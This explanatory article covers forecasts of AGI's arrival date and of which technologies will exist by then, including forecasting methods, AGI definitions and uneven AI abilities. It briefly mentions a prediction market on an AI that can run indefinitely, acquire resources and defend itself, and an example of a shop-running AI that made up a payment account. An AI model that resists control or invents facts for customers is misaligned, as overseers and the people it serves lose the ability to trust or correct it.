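# Which technologies would exist when artificial general intelligence first arrives

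## What the question asks, and why the answer depends on the date

Artificial general intelligence (AGI) is AI that can do essentially all the cognitive work of skilled humans at least as well as they do. Narrow AI matches or beats humans at only some kinds of work. The term covers programs built for a single job as well as broad models with large gaps in their abilities. Experts disagree by decades about when AGI will arrive, and a few people in the industry think it already has.

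Arguments about the consequences of AGI usually make assumptions about the rest of the world when AGI arrives, such as how many robots an AGI could direct, how well computer networks are defended, and how easily someone could make a virus to order. Background technology means any technology other than AGI that exists when AGI arrives. It matters because an AGI in a world of automated factories could do things that an AGI relying on people for physical work could not. It also matters for humans, who might by then have better tools for checking what an AI system is doing, or worse habits of public debate.

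### A changed world or the present one

Kokotajlo (2020), in *Relevant pre-AGI possibilities*, objected to the habit of imagining AGI in a world basically like the present. Almost everyone agrees, he wrote, that the world will differ in important ways by then. He suggested either reasoning so abstractly that the conclusions hold whatever happens, or listing particular changes that might come first and checking one's reasoning against them. He took the second approach, starting from a project at the research group AI Impacts, and compiled 47 entries, each a change that was plausible and probably relevant to AI safety or AI policy. He marked each entry with what it might affect, such as the time it takes to develop AGI, the technical difficulty of making it safe, or how easily governments and companies could coordinate.

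Many entries are technologies, such as advanced 3D printing, persuasion tools and brain scanning. Others are events, such as a large war, an economic collapse or the formation of a world government. Some entries contradict each other. Computing hardware improves dramatically in one, for example, and stagnates in another. The list is therefore a set of prompts rather than a forecast. Kokotajlo gave readers a button that draws random futures from it, and warned that he had spent little time on any single item.

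Such a list can be useful for judging plans to contain AGI. One entry is that all the hardware for AI research depends on chip production in a handful of places, so one country, or a few together, might be able to restrict the research by controlling the supply. Another is hardware overhang, a stock of computing hardware large enough to run very many copies of AGI as soon as the software exists. A plan to contain AGI by cutting off new chips looks promising if only the first entry is considered, but much weaker when the second is included, because the chips that matter would already be in data centres.

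The opposite approach, nearcasting, deliberately assumes that advanced AI arrives in a world otherwise similar to today's. The name plays on "nowcasting", which means estimating who would win an election if it took place today. Nearcasters treat this familiar setting as a starting point rather than a prediction, and then ask how a different setting would change their conclusions. They argue that worlds where AGI comes soon deserve extra attention because those worlds will most resemble the present and leave people the least time to react. If analysts repeat the exercise every few years, they can see which of their recommendations still hold.

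Nearcasting has weak points, some of which its advocates concede. People may be bad at reasoning about hypothetical futures. Critics of the name add that nearcasts, unlike election nowcasts, have no record to test them against. Nearcasters also assume a very fast transition before they examine anything else, because if transformative AI is a year away and the world still looks like the present, the change from one to the other must be very fast.

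One reader, commenting on Kokotajlo's list, assumed by default that the world would not look very different in strategically relevant ways. The reader saw no strong reason to think otherwise, but still favoured thinking about big possible changes. Kokotajlo replied that he had perhaps been overconfident, having generalised from the people he had talked to, and that his standard for strategic relevance was somewhat low. That low standard explains much of the disagreement. A change meets it by shifting AGI's date a little or making one policy harder to carry out, and dozens of such changes could happen while the reader's assumption still held. Some, such as code-completing software, have happened since 2020. The two views conflict only over the large entries, such as factories that build with molecular precision or humans with engineered minds. Whether any of those comes before AGI depends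 heavily on how long AGI takes and how one defines it.

### What counts as AGI

Metaculus is a website that pools its users' forecasts, and one of its longest-running questions on the subject is Metaculus' *When will the first general AI system be devised* (2020). A system has to meet four conditions, which Longterm Wiki gives in short form:

- It passes a demanding Turing test, in which judges converse with a machine and try to tell it from a human.
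- It has general robotic capabilities, enough to put together a 1:8 scale model of a Ferrari 312 T4 or something equivalent.
- It answers at least 75% of questions correctly in every subject of MMLU, a broad academic test, and 90% on average.
- It solves at least 90% of the programming problems in the APPS benchmark at the first attempt.

Because the second condition requires robotics, AGI on this definition cannot arrive before dexterous robots exist. *Shrinking AGI timelines*, a review of expert forecasts by the careers charity 80,000 Hours, argues that this condition makes the definition too strict, since robotics lags behind other AI and a system could do remote office work or help with research long before it could build the model car. The review also considers the definition too loose, because none of the four conditions requires long stretches of independent work or new scientific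 ideas, so a system might meet them all and still be unable to do most remote jobs.

The Forecasting Research Institute's *Experts and Superforecasters Update Their AI Timelines* (2026), which surveys a panel of AI experts and other forecasters, defines AGI as a commercially available system that outperforms the 90th-percentile professional, by the standard of 2025, in every primarily non-physical occupation. The system must do so on at least 90% of the economically useful non-physical tasks in each occupation, and running it may cost no more than five times the equivalent human labour. The definition requires no physical ability, so robots could still be as clumsy as they are today when AGI arrives. Kokotajlo's list includes an "expensive AGI", which is more intelligent than any human but vastly more costly to run. That system would be too expensive to count as AGI under the panel's definition,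 so it would be a background technology that exists before AGI and could already be working on the most valuable scientific and military problems.

*A Definition of AGI* (Hendrycks, Song and colleagues, 2025) defines AGI without reference to robots or jobs, as AI that matches or exceeds the cognitive versatility and proficiency of a well-educated adult. Its tests are adapted from those that psychologists give to people. They cover ten abilities worth 10% each, and a total of 100% signifies AGI. GPT-4, from 2023, scored 27%, and GPT-5, from 2025, scored 57%. GPT-5's scores varied widely between abilities. It earned the full 10% in mathematics and in reading and writing, 4% in visual processing, and 0% in long-term memory storage, the ability to keep learning from recent experience. Hendrycks and colleagues omitted motor skills and touch because they wanted to measure the mind and not its actuators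 or sensors.

Because the ten abilities carry equal weight and all must reach the human level, a gap in just one can delay AGI until it closes. Suppose memory storage stays near zero for ten years while everything else improves. By then AI might do much of the world's laboratory analysis and programming, and whatever it helped to invent in those years would count as background technology. Under a looser definition, AGI would have arrived earlier and the same inventions would be credited to it, though they would have appeared in the same years.

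### Whether AGI is already here

The choice of definition came into dispute when OpenAI released GPT-6 Astra in September 2026. Nvidia's chief executive, Jensen Huang, declared that AGI had arrived, and OpenAI's president, Greg Brockman, said that for him personally "we're there". The AGI Society's *Evaluating Recent Claims of AGI* (2026) points out that neither man named a definition, test or threshold. OpenAI's Charter defines AGI as "highly autonomous systems that outperform humans at most economically valuable ...", but the company did not formally claim in its launch materials that Astra meets this definition, according to Business Standard's *OpenAI's GPT-6 Astra revives AGI debate as autonomy, cyber skills improve*.

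The best evidence for the claim comes from ARC-AGI-3, a benchmark that places an AI in unfamiliar, game-like environments without instructions. Astra scored 99.9% with software that let it keep its reasoning from one move to the next, and 62.7% under the standard conditions that allow comparison between companies. Live Science's *OpenAI claims we've entered the AGI era* reported that the benchmark's organisers said even a perfect score would not prove AGI, because closed puzzle environments lack the open-ended complexity of the real world. Gary Marcus, a cognitive scientist who co-wrote *A Definition of AGI*, argued that Astra falls short of conventional definitions and that announcing AGI without first defining it confuses the debate (Expansión, *La AGI ha llegado*, 2026).

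The claim looks wrong under the Forecasting Research Institute's definition. Business Standard reports that Astra scored 59.3% on a benchmark of realistic office tasks and 41.4% on one that tests the automation of multi-step workflows. Benchmarks measure job performance imperfectly, but a system that beat the top tenth of professionals in every desk occupation should do better than that. *Definitional alignment before capability alignment* (2026), which compares families of definitions, concludes that the systems tested in 2025 fail the psychometric definition because it requires parity across the whole cognitive profile. If Huang and Brockman are nonetheless right, the other technologies in existence when AGI arrived are those of September 2026, and no forecast is needed.

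### Existing and being in use

A technology exists once someone has shown that it works, and it is deployed once people or institutions use it widely enough to change what they can do. A single machine that built the model Ferrari in the Metaculus question in front of judges would show that dexterous robots exist. If the system also passed the other three tests, it would count as AGI on that definition, which requires only that someone devise, test and publicly announce the system. But one robot in a laboratory would change almost nothing about what an AGI or a government could do in the physical world. To change that, factories would have to build such robots by the million, and other firms would have to buy them, maintain them and arrange work around them.

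Kokotajlo had a similar distinction in mind when he asked readers for the chance of each entry occurring "in a strategically relevant way". Without this distinction, a forecast can be right that a technology will be invented but wrong about how much it will affect the world. This matters most if AGI comes early, because inventions can appear at any time but deployment takes years.

### Four years or twenty-four

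In a copy of Metaculus's forecasts from autumn 2026, the median date for the first general AI system was November 2030, and the middle half of the probability ran from March 2028 to October 2036. The Forecasting Research Institute's experts, who answered in April and May 2026, gave a median of 2050. Other groups' forecasts fall between these dates or near the later one.

| Forecasters | Year of forecast | Test for AGI | 25% chance by | 50% chance by |
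|---|---|---|---|---|
| Users of Metaculus | 2026 | Four tests, one of them robotic | March 2028 | November 2030 |
| Published AI researchers, in 80,000 Hours | 2023 | Every task better or more cheaply than humans | Early 2030s | 2047 |
| Experts, in Forecasting Research Institute | 2026 | All mainly non-physical occupations | 2039* | 2050* |
| Superforecasters, in Forecasting Research Institute | 2026 | All mainly non-physical occupations | Not given | 2047* |

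*If AGI arrives before 2100.

The panel estimated how likely it is that most of its members will agree before 2100 that AGI exists, and in what year this would happen if it does. The median answers were 80% and 2050, which together give roughly a 40% chance of AGI by 2050 (80% of 50%). This figure is approximate because the two medians need not come from the same people, but it puts the year by which AGI has a 50% chance of arriving some years after 2050.

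Definitions explain only part of the gap between the forecasts. The Metaculus question includes a robot, which should make its standard harder to meet, yet its date is twenty years earlier. Part of the reason must be the panel's very high bar for professional work, and another part is who made the forecasts. 80,000 Hours notes that Metaculus users seem unusually interested in AI, and that superforecasters (people with a record of accurate predictions about world events) gave only a 25% chance by 2048 when they considered the Metaculus definition in 2022, before ChatGPT's release.

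The early date has also shifted. An older copy of the Metaculus question shows a median of April 2030. By February 2026, according to 80,000 Hours, the median was 2033, and by autumn it had returned to 2030. The forecast for a separate question about "weakly general" AI has moved too. The Decoder's *Forecasting community Metaculus predicts human-like AI by 2026* recorded a prediction of January 2026, but by autumn 2026 the median was September 2027. It makes more sense to plan for both 2030 and 2050 than to pick one as the answer.

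If the computing power a dollar buys doubles every two years, it grows fourfold by the early date, four years away, and about four-thousandfold by the late date, twenty-four years away. A catastrophe with a 1% chance each year has about a 4% chance of happening before the early date and a 21% chance before the late one. Money can hardly change the pace of some processes. For example, a child born in 2027 after genetic selection among embryos would be three years old at the early date and twenty-three at the late one, old enough to be starting a research career.

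If AGI arrived in four years, most of the physical technology around it would be things that factories already make or laboratories have already shown to work, but the quantities could be very different. Epoch AI's *How fast could robot production scale up* extends present production trends to 2031 and gets a world with about 75 million humanoid robots and 312 million drones. Epoch AI calls the extrapolation naive, and young industries rarely keep up their early growth rates. Still, it is a reason not to take "a world like today's" too literally, even if AGI arrives early.

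The late date implies a long period in which AI is powerful without being general. The median expert on the Forecasting Research Institute panel expects that by 2030 AI will complete, with 80% success, software tasks that take a human expert eight hours. That is two decades before the same panel's date for AGI. On average, the experts also give a 70% chance that by 2040 AI will have affected society at least as much as electricity did, including an 11% chance that its effect will be comparable to the rise of humans. If these forecasts are right, narrow AI will have been changing the world for many years by the time AGI arrives, and nearcasting would describe that world badly.

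The date is still an imperfect measure of progress. If AGI arrived by 2030, AI would have advanced very fast, and technologies made mostly of software would probably be well ahead of those that need clinical trials, new power stations or a generation of children to grow up. Narrow AI might also speed up research in other fields, which is the first possibility on Kokotajlo's list, so the four years left could bring more than four years of ordinary progress. If AGI arrived in 2050, something would have slowed AI down. If the cause was a technical obstacle specific to AI, other technologies would have had two more decades to mature, but a long war or a collapse in investment would have held many of them back too.

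## How such forecasts are made and how well they have done

Someone who wants to know whether a technology will exist before AGI can ask forecasters which will come first, or calculate the answer from separate forecasts of the two dates. Other methods are to survey experts, sample possible futures at random, or describe a single future in detail. Most of these forecasts can't be checked until AGI arrives. For now, the main tests are whether the methods agree and how well forecasters have done on questions that were settled sooner.

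### Asking which comes first

An order-of-arrival question asks which of two developments will come first, so a forecaster can answer it without a firm opinion about either date. Someone might have no idea whether AGI is five or fifty years away and still be confident that nobody will have copied a human brain into software by then. Metaculus' *Will human brain emulation be the first successful route* (2016) asks whether human-level digital intelligence will first come from whole brain emulation, software that reproduces a particular brain from a detailed scan. By October 2025, the combined forecast of 434 people was 1.3%. Another Metaculus question, on whether mind uploading (another name for the same technology) will happen before AGI, stood at 0.5% in 2026 with 92 forecasters.

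A forecasting question about when a technology will arrive needs a sign of arrival that anyone could check. *AI safety forecasting questions* (2023), a list of proposed questions, covers unusual kinds of computing hardware because some models of AI progress depend on them. Its question about optical computers is in what year 3,000 of them will first be sold, which is a modest test of deployment as well as existence. Arrival is harder to define for AGI. *Forecasting AGI*, a comparison of prediction markets, discusses one that pays out if OpenAI announces that it has created AGI. The company could make that announcement to promote its products, so even a perfectly priced market might reveal little about when AGI will exist.

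Some of the most direct questions are on Manifold, a website where users bet play money by buying and selling shares in an outcome. The price of a share serves as the probability of that outcome. Manifold's *Will we get AGI before we get fusion reactors?* stood at 56% on 6 April 2025, when 76 people had traded in it. A reactor counts if it runs continuously for 24 hours while producing at least as much electricity as it uses. Related markets put the chance that AGI would come before the millionth humanoid robot at 60%, and before room-temperature superconductors at 83%.

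A market with few traders deserves much less trust. Manifold's *Which events will happen before AGI is released (Hendrycks definition >95%)?* comes closest to the subject, because traders bet on which of eight events will precede AGI. To count as AGI, a system must score above 95% on the ten-ability test described earlier and be available to customers. On 6 December 2025 traders gave a 48% chance that unemployment in the United States would exceed 10% before AGI. They gave a 54% chance that, before AGI, METR, an organisation that tests what AI systems can do, or a similar body would judge some AI able to run indefinitely, acquire resources and defend itself. But only seven people had traded. The leading prices were the same as five weeks earlier, and a listing in Accrue's *Manifold Creator* showed nine traders in June 2026. Five of the eight prices lay between 46% and 61%, about what one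 would expect if traders had no strong view.

Manifold reports that its forecasts fall on average within four percentage points of the true probability. That average covers the whole site, so it is weak evidence about a market with seven traders that closes in 2035. A trader who spots a mistake in such a market may have to tie up money for years to profit from it, so mistakes can persist. On 9 April 2025, the related markets listed under Manifold's *Will we get AGI before 2036?* gave superintelligence a 23% chance of arriving before 2029 but a 16% chance of arriving before 2030. At least one of these prices was wrong, since anything that happens before 2029 also happens before 2030.

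The rules can also change while a market is open. The price in Manifold's *Will we get AGI before 2029?* fell from 52% in April 2025 to 29% a year later, with 249 traders. In between, a moderator tied the result to that of a different market. The user who created this family of markets had deleted their account, according to a comment under Manifold's *Will we get AGI before 2026?*, and the traders had to discuss what the questions should mean. Some of the fall may therefore reflect the new rule rather than changed opinions about AI.

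### Combining two dates

Most technologies have no order-of-arrival question, but many have a forecast date, and a forecaster can combine that with a forecast for AGI. Call the technology X. For each future year, take the chance that AGI arrives in that year and multiply it by the chance that X has arrived by then. The sum of these products over all years is the probability that X comes first. With ever shorter periods in place of years, the sum becomes an integral:

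P(X before AGI) = ∫ f(t) · F(t) dt

Here t is the time from now, f(t) is the probability density of AGI's date, and F(t) is the probability that X has arrived by time t. This form of the formula assumes the two dates are independent, so learning one would not change the forecast for the other.

The simplest case is one in which each technology has the same chance of arriving in every year until it does. A technology with a median wait of 20 years then has a 3.4% chance each year. If AGI has a median wait of 4 years, its yearly chance is 16%. In any short period, the chances that X or AGI arrives stand in the ratio of their rates. That ratio never changes, so it also fixes the chance that X wins the race. Since a rate is inversely proportional to the median wait, the integral reduces to

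P(X before AGI) = m_A / (m_A + m_X)

where m_A and m_X are the median waits for AGI and for X. With X at 20 years and AGI at 4, the result is 4/24, or 17%. If AGI is 24 years away, roughly where the Forecasting Research Institute's experts put it, the result is 24/44, or 55%. X is the same technology with the same prospects in both calculations.

The table gives these results along with three changes to the assumptions about X.

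| Assumption about X | AGI's median wait is 4 years | AGI's median wait is 24 years |
|---|---|---|
| Constant yearly chance, median wait of 20 years | 17% | 55% |
| AI research tools triple the yearly chance | 37.5% | 78% |
| X is impossible for 5 years, then has the original yearly chance | 7% | 47% |
| X needs four stages in sequence, with a median total of 20 years | 7% | 56% |

If narrow AI tripled the yearly chance that X is developed, X's median wait would fall from 20 years to 6 years and 8 months. With a median wait of 4 years for AGI, the chance that X arrives first would then be 4/(4 + 6.67), or 37.5%. This speedup is the main reason to think that narrow AI could produce many new technologies before AGI arrives, even if AGI arrives soon.

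A lead time, by contrast, lowers the chance that X arrives before AGI. Lead time is the shortest time in which a technology could go from its present state to working use, whatever the effort. Suppose it is five years for X, and the median wait for AGI is four years. There is a 42% chance that AGI is still absent after five years. If it is, X has a 17% chance of arriving first, as before, so its overall chance is 42% of 17%, or 7%. If research tools triple X's yearly chance of arriving after the lead time but cannot shorten the lead time itself, the overall chance is 16%, close to the original 17%. Whether narrow AI can shorten the lead time, for example by replacing a clinical trial with a simulation, may therefore matter as much as how far it speeds up the research.

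A constant yearly chance implies that X is as likely to arrive next year as in any later year that begins without it. This is a poor model for a technology that engineers build in stages, because they cannot test a prototype before they have made one. It might suit a discovery that anyone could make at any moment. In the last row of the table, X must pass through four stages, each with its own constant chance of completion. The median time to complete all four is still 20 years, but the chance that X precedes an early AGI drops from 17% to 7%, because all four stages would have to go quickly. The stages make almost no difference to the chance that X precedes a late AGI.

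The Metaculus forecast for the first general AI system fits the constant model fairly well. The middle half of its probability runs from about one and a half to ten years after autumn 2026, while a constant yearly chance with a four-year median gives a range of 1.7 to eight years. The forecast puts more probability on a long delay, which would give X more time, so 17% is probably a few points too low.

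### Two checks on the calculation

Forecasters have estimated both when brain emulation will arrive and whether it will come before AGI. In October 2025, the median of 173 forecasts on Metaculus' *When will the human brain first be successfully emulated in full?* (2019) was November 2073, about 47 years after autumn 2026. The constant-chance formula gives emulation an 8% chance of coming first with AGI four years away, and 13% with AGI in 2033, the Metaculus median of early 2026. When Metaculus asked forecasters for this chance directly, the answers were 1.3% and 0.5%, roughly a tenth as high.

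Most of the gap probably arises because emulation has to pass through several stages. *Will whole brain emulation arrive before other forms of AGI?* explains that nobody yet has scanners good enough for a human brain or the neuroscience to interpret the scans, and that computing power may be lacking too. A model with constant yearly chances allows for all of these to be ready next year. Anders Sandberg, who has studied emulation for many years, instead used a computer simulation that generates many possible histories of the field. His median date for emulation is 2064, nine years earlier than the Metaculus median, but he would not necessarily give emulation a better chance of arriving before an early AGI.

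Another part of the gap may come from dependence between the dates. In some of the futures where emulation exists by 2073, AGI came first and helped to invent it. Those futures make the forecast date earlier without raising the chance that emulation comes first. In the formula, F(t) should be the chance that X has arrived by time t without AGI's help. Manifold's *Conditional on no AGI, will a human brain be uploaded before 2053?* measures something close to this, and it stood at 38% in December 2025. In the constant model, that corresponds to a median wait of about 39 years and a 9% chance of preceding an AGI four years away. On these figures, dependence explains little of the gap, though the market's price came from only seven traders.

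Fusion allows a fuller check, because in April 2025 Manifold had separate prices for fusion and for AGI in almost every year up to 2040. The AGI prices were listed in *Will we get AGI before 2030?*, which had 224 traders. Multiplying the two sets of chances year by year and adding the products, without assuming a constant chance, gives AGI roughly a two-thirds chance of coming first. The market on which would come first was at 56%. Dependence between the two technologies cannot explain the difference. If AGI would speed up fusion, the fusion prices already include some reactors built with its help, and excluding those would raise AGI's chance of coming first above two-thirds. Traders in the market on the order were apparently not checking it against the other markets. The calculated figure seems better, since far more people had bet on the AGI date than on the order.

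Market prices can in principle show how closely forecasters think the arrivals of different technologies are linked. If AGI, fusion and practical quantum computers were independent, the chance of having all three by a given date would be the product of their separate chances. A price above that product would mean that traders expect the technologies to arrive together. Traders in Manifold's *Will AGI, net positive nuclear fusion, and practical quantum computers be realized* raised this idea, and one expected a strong link because AGI would greatly speed up the other two. A version of the market for the end of 2029 stood at 8% in October 2025, but it had only 19 traders, too few to measure such a link.

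### Panels and surveys of experts

In a survey, the organisers choose who answers, ask everyone the same questions at about the same time and publish the median. They can repeat the questions later to see how the answers change. Respondents usually know the subject better than the users of a forecasting website, but they may have little practice at forecasting.

Forecasters have tended to expect slower progress in AI than occurred. In surveys from the late 2010s, AI researchers' median date for human-level machine intelligence was about 2060. In the 2023 survey it was 2047. If the earlier estimates had been right on average, new evidence would have been as likely to push the date back as to bring it forward, but four more years of evidence brought it forward by about thirteen years. Superforecasters' estimates also moved earlier. In 2022 they gave a 25% chance of AGI by 2048, and in the Forecasting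 Research Institute's 2026 survey they gave a 50% chance by 2047, though the later estimate used a different definition and assumed that AGI arrives this century.

None of this proves that the present dates are still too late. AGI has not arrived on either definition, so we can measure only the revisions, not the final error. Crowds can also overcorrect. According to The Decoder, the Metaculus median for "weakly general" AI moved from October 2042 to January 2026 in about a year, so one of those medians must be wrong by at least eight years. January 2026 then passed with the question still open. A median is only the date by which forecasters see even odds, so a single miss does not show that the forecast was bad, but a swing of nearly seventeen years in about twelve months suggests that the forecasters had little firm evidence to go on.

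Errors in AGI's forecast date also affect the estimated order of arrival. If the late date of 24 years became 13 years earlier, as the researchers' median did, the chance that X comes first would fall from 55% to 35%. The dates that experts on X give may also need adjusting. A fusion engineer who estimates when a reactor will work probably assumes ordinary progress, without AGI and with little help from narrow AI. Leaving out AGI's help is correct for F(t), but the estimate should include help from narrow AI.

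### Drawing futures at random

All the methods so far take one technology at a time. An AGI would arrive in a world with some combination of them, and even 47 possible changes that either happen or not give more than a hundred trillion combinations. Kokotajlo and Asya Bergal dealt with this by making a button that samples possible futures. The user first gives each entry in the 2020 list a probability of occurring before advanced AGI. Each press of the button then produces one possible future, and an entry with a probability of 0.3 appears in about three out of ten futures.

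One benefit is that users find out what their probabilities imply. Kokotajlo concluded that he had set all of his too high because the futures they produced were too crazy. A person can easily give 47 developments a 40% chance each without noticing that this means expecting about 19 upheavals.

The main weakness, which the two of them pointed out, is that the button treats the entries as independent. It can draw two entries that contradict each other, and the user then has to discard one or draw again. A less visible problem is that many entries share causes, above all the date of AGI. Suppose AGI is equally likely to come early or late, and each entry has a 5% chance of coming before AGI if AGI is early and a 35% chance if it is late. The average is 20%, so the user enters 0.2 and gets futures with about nine changes. But an early AGI would arrive after two or three changes and a late one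 after about sixteen, so most of the button's futures would resemble neither case.

Kokotajlo offered a recursive version that mostly avoids this:

1. Give each entry the probability that it will happen in the next five years.
2. Draw a future and record it as the history of those years.
3. Revise every probability for the following five years in the light of what has just happened.
4. Repeat, drawing a random number for each year to decide whether AGI arrives in it.

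AGI now has a definite date in every history, and an early date leaves less time for other developments to come first. The revisions also let one event make another more or less likely. The method is laborious, since a single history takes many judgements and a useful sample would need hundreds of histories.

In 2020 Kokotajlo wrote up one history produced in this way, and part of it can now be checked. For the years to 2025 he drew better hardware, prediction tools, stronger counterespionage, new ways to make binding commitments, worse public debate and the automation of labour. In the story he based on these, Tesla finishes its self-driving software in 2021, and about ten million Americans have lost driving jobs by 2025. Nothing close to that happened. The draw for 2025 to 2030 produced intense public attention to AI, a movement to restrict it and enormous investment in AI hardware, all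 of which are recognisable in 2026. But in the story the attention comes largely from lost jobs, and the language models that actually attracted it play almost no part. One inaccurate history is only weak evidence against the method, because a random draw is supposed to be one possibility among many. A fair test would score the probabilities he entered, across all the entries, once the periods had ended.

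### Writing one future period by period

A scenario writer decides what happens in one period, then what would probably happen in the next, and so on. Kokotajlo used this method in *What 2026 Looks Like*, published in 2021. He had meant to continue to AGI and beyond, but says he "chickened out" and stopped at 2026. *AI 2027*, which he wrote with the AI Futures Project team, continues to superhuman AI. The team says it based the scenario on extrapolated trends, wargames, expert comments, experience working at OpenAI and earlier forecasting successes.

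The method's strength is that it makes writers keep their forecasts consistent. A writer who describes a data centre running in one year must also account for its construction in earlier years, and for how governments and rival companies might react in the meantime. Neither a question about order of arrival nor a formula requires this.

It works poorly when the writer always chooses the most likely next step. If a scenario has ten steps and each has an 80% chance given the ones before it, the whole has an 11% chance. The scenario will also contain too few surprises. Suppose each of the 47 entries on the 2020 list had a 10% chance of happening in some five-year period. A writer who considered them one at a time would leave them all out because each is unlikely, yet on average between four and five would happen. Leaving them out may do little harm in a story about AI companies, but it matters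 a great deal for background technology, because the scenario will tend to look like the present plus better AI whether or not the writer expects that. Kokotajlo thought the recursive draw was less biased than the usual way of imagining detailed futures, and this is one good reason to agree.

Almost any detailed scenario gets something wrong, so it makes more sense to check whether its trends ran at the predicted speed and how many of its separate claims came true than to judge the whole scenario right or wrong. Even a good record needs a discount for selection, because people remember the scenarios that did well and forget the rest. *What 2026 Looks Like*, for example, came a year after the same writer's story in which robot taxis put ten million people out of work.

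### The 2020 list six years on

The entries on Kokotajlo's list that have most clearly come true are about language software. He described narrow AI with a good grasp of human language, including concepts such as "moral" and "honest", and software that completes code the way a phone completes a text message. Both are now ordinary products. The entries about attention and money have also come true, since the public and governments follow AGI far more closely than in 2020 and companies are racing to build it.

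The entries about matter and biology have not come true. There are no nanofactories, drugs that noticeably speed up science, or people with dramatically enhanced genes, and no new source has made energy drastically cheaper. Several social entries can't be scored. For instance, the list gives no threshold for a "deterioration" in how society finds the truth, so a reader can count that entry as either a hit or a miss.

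Six years are too few to establish that software arrives before AGI and physical technology does not. A technology with a constant yearly chance of arriving and a median wait of 20 years would have only a 19% chance of arriving within six years, and there would be a 44% chance that none of four independent technologies of that kind arrived in that time. Their absence so far is even weaker evidence if they have to pass through stages.

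## AI systems short of general intelligence

AI that falls short of AGI will exist when AGI arrives, and how powerful it is will depend on how evenly AI abilities improve. If all of them reached the human level in the same month, the world would go from helpful tools to AGI almost at once. If they reached it years apart, AI would outdo people at much of their work during those years and would change the world before AGI arrived.

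### The argument from uneven progress

AGI must match skilled humans at essentially every kind of cognitive work, so it arrives only when the slowest ability catches up. Let T₁ be the date when AI reaches the human level at one ability, T₂ the date for another, and so on up to Tₙ. Then

T(AGI) = max(T₁, T₂, …, Tₙ)

When AGI arrives, AI has been past the human level at ability i for T(AGI) − Tᵢ years. The table gives an example with six abilities and invented dates.

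| Ability | AI reaches human level | Lead when AGI arrives in 2038 | Lead if AI learns on the job by 2030 |
|---|---|---|---|
| Mathematics | 2026 | 12 years | 8 years |
| Programming | 2028 | 10 years | 6 years |
| Data analysis | 2029 | 9 years | 5 years |
| Office work | 2031 | 7 years | 3 years |
| Choosing research directions | 2034 | 4 years | None |
| Learning on the job | 2038 | None | 4 years |

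AGI arrives in 2038, when AI learns on the job as well as a new employee does. By then it has been ahead of humans at the other five abilities for an average of 8.4 years. If it learned that well by 2030, AGI would arrive in 2034 and the average lead would fall to 5.2 years. Faster progress in mathematics would lengthen the average lead but would not bring AGI forward.

Other dates would give other leads. Suppose the dates fall independently and at random in a window of W years, with every moment equally likely. When the last of n abilities reaches the human level, the expected average lead of the others is

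W × n / (2(n + 1))

With six abilities and a 20-year window, the lead is 8.6 years. Ten abilities would raise it only to 9.1 years, but six abilities and a two-year window would cut it to about ten months. The lead therefore depends much more on the length of the window than on how many abilities the mind is divided into.

A lead in years does not measure how much better than humans the AI has become. *General capability—and capabilities generally—have no good y-axis* points out that AI capability has no scale on which one more point always means the same amount of improvement. Without such a scale, we can still find the date when an AI overtook people by comparing it with them, but we cannot measure how far beyond them it has gone.

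Astral Codex Ten's *My AI Opinions* defines AGI as AI intelligent enough for 90% of knowledge-work jobs. It gives rough odds for how soon afterward AI will be obviously smarter than the top human geniuses in 90% of fields: 25% for less than one year, 50% for less than four, and 75% for less than ten. If the same odds held for a single ability, AI in the first version of the example would probably have surpassed the best human mathematicians and programmers well before 2038. In chess and Go, AI went from first beating professionals to beating everyone in only a few years. Progress in other fields could slow near the top of the human range, however, because AI would have less human work of that quality to learn from.

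The 90% threshold also weakens the argument, because the slowest abilities don't delay AGI if they matter only to the remaining 10% of jobs. Ignoring the slowest of the six abilities would move AGI from 2038 to 2034.

### Abilities that improve together or hold each other back

The crossing dates might be close together, because developers train one large model on nearly everything and a better model usually improves at many tasks at once. The Epoch Capabilities Index combines many benchmarks into one score, which Lee breaks down by subject in *GPT-6 Astra leads on math benchmarks, but not on software engineering*. Astra scored 170 on mathematics and 164 on software engineering, where Anthropic's Claude Fable 5.1 scored 167. Epoch AI estimates that the best overall score rises by 14 points a year, according to *ИИ-агенты OpenAI уже самостоятельно выполняют 46% коротких исследовательских задач*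 (2026). If the separate scales are comparable, Astra's six-point gap equals about five months of progress, far less than the gaps in the table.

In mathematics and programming, unlike many other kinds of work, a computer can check whether a proof is valid or a program passes its tests. Developers can therefore use reinforcement learning, training models on millions of attempts with automatic rewards for success. Epoch AI's *Have AI capabilities accelerated* finds that the recent acceleration is concentrated in these two fields, and warns that progress may not have sped up as much on tasks whose answers are harder to check. Nobody can score a choice of research direction until years later. Progress may therefore remain uneven for as long as developers depend on quick, automatic feedback.

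A second problem with the argument is that one missing ability may hold back many others. METR's *Measuring AI Ability to Complete Long Tasks* (2025) observed that AI agents, programs that act over many steps to reach a goal, seemed to struggle more with stringing actions together than with any single step. An agent that gets each step right 99% of the time would seem nearly perfect if tested one step at a time, but if it cannot correct its mistakes, it completes a 100-step task only 37% of the time.

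Learning on the job could be a larger obstacle of this kind. Most employees are of limited use in their first week and improve as they learn how the organisation works, but current models keep little of what they learn from one job to the next. Developers give them files for notes, but *My AI Opinions* raises the possibility that these will never make up for the lack of real memory. If so, AI could outperform programmers on every test and still be unable to replace one. In the example, AI would get superhuman scores in programming and office work for years, but would change whole professions only in 2038, when it gained the missing ability. Mathematics would be less affected, because a problem usually contains everything needed to solve it.

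Astra's results on the ARC-AGI-3 games are consistent with this account, since it scored far higher with software that let it keep its reasoning between moves. Live Science reports that Astra needed 51.7% fewer actions per level than the human solvers, on average, so the memory aid apparently turned an unreliable player into one more efficient than people. OpenAI designed the software and rival developers cannot use it, so part of the gain may come from features other than memory. A game that lasts minutes is also a much easier test of memory than a year in a job.

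### Strong in mathematics, weak in judgement

People in the field call this uneven profile "jagged". Toner's *Taking Jaggedness Seriously* traces the word to a study co-written by Ethan Mollick. *Characterizing Model Jaggedness Supports Safety and Usability* (Morris, Altman and colleagues, 2026) defines jagged models as ones that perform like experts on many hard tasks but fail at others that most people find simple. Toner's examples include an AI that ran a small shop for Anthropic's staff. It sometimes invented the account customers should pay into, and it sold metal cubes at a loss because it had not looked up what they cost.

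Mathematics is one of AI's strongest areas. Epoch AI maintains FrontierMath Tier 4, a set of research-level problems. QbitAI's *The last high wall of AI mathematics has fallen!* (2026) reports that the best score was about 5% when the set launched in July 2025, and that Astra reached 97.6% on a corrected version in September 2026. Such scores measure what AI can do when someone else has chosen the problem and can recognise a correct answer.

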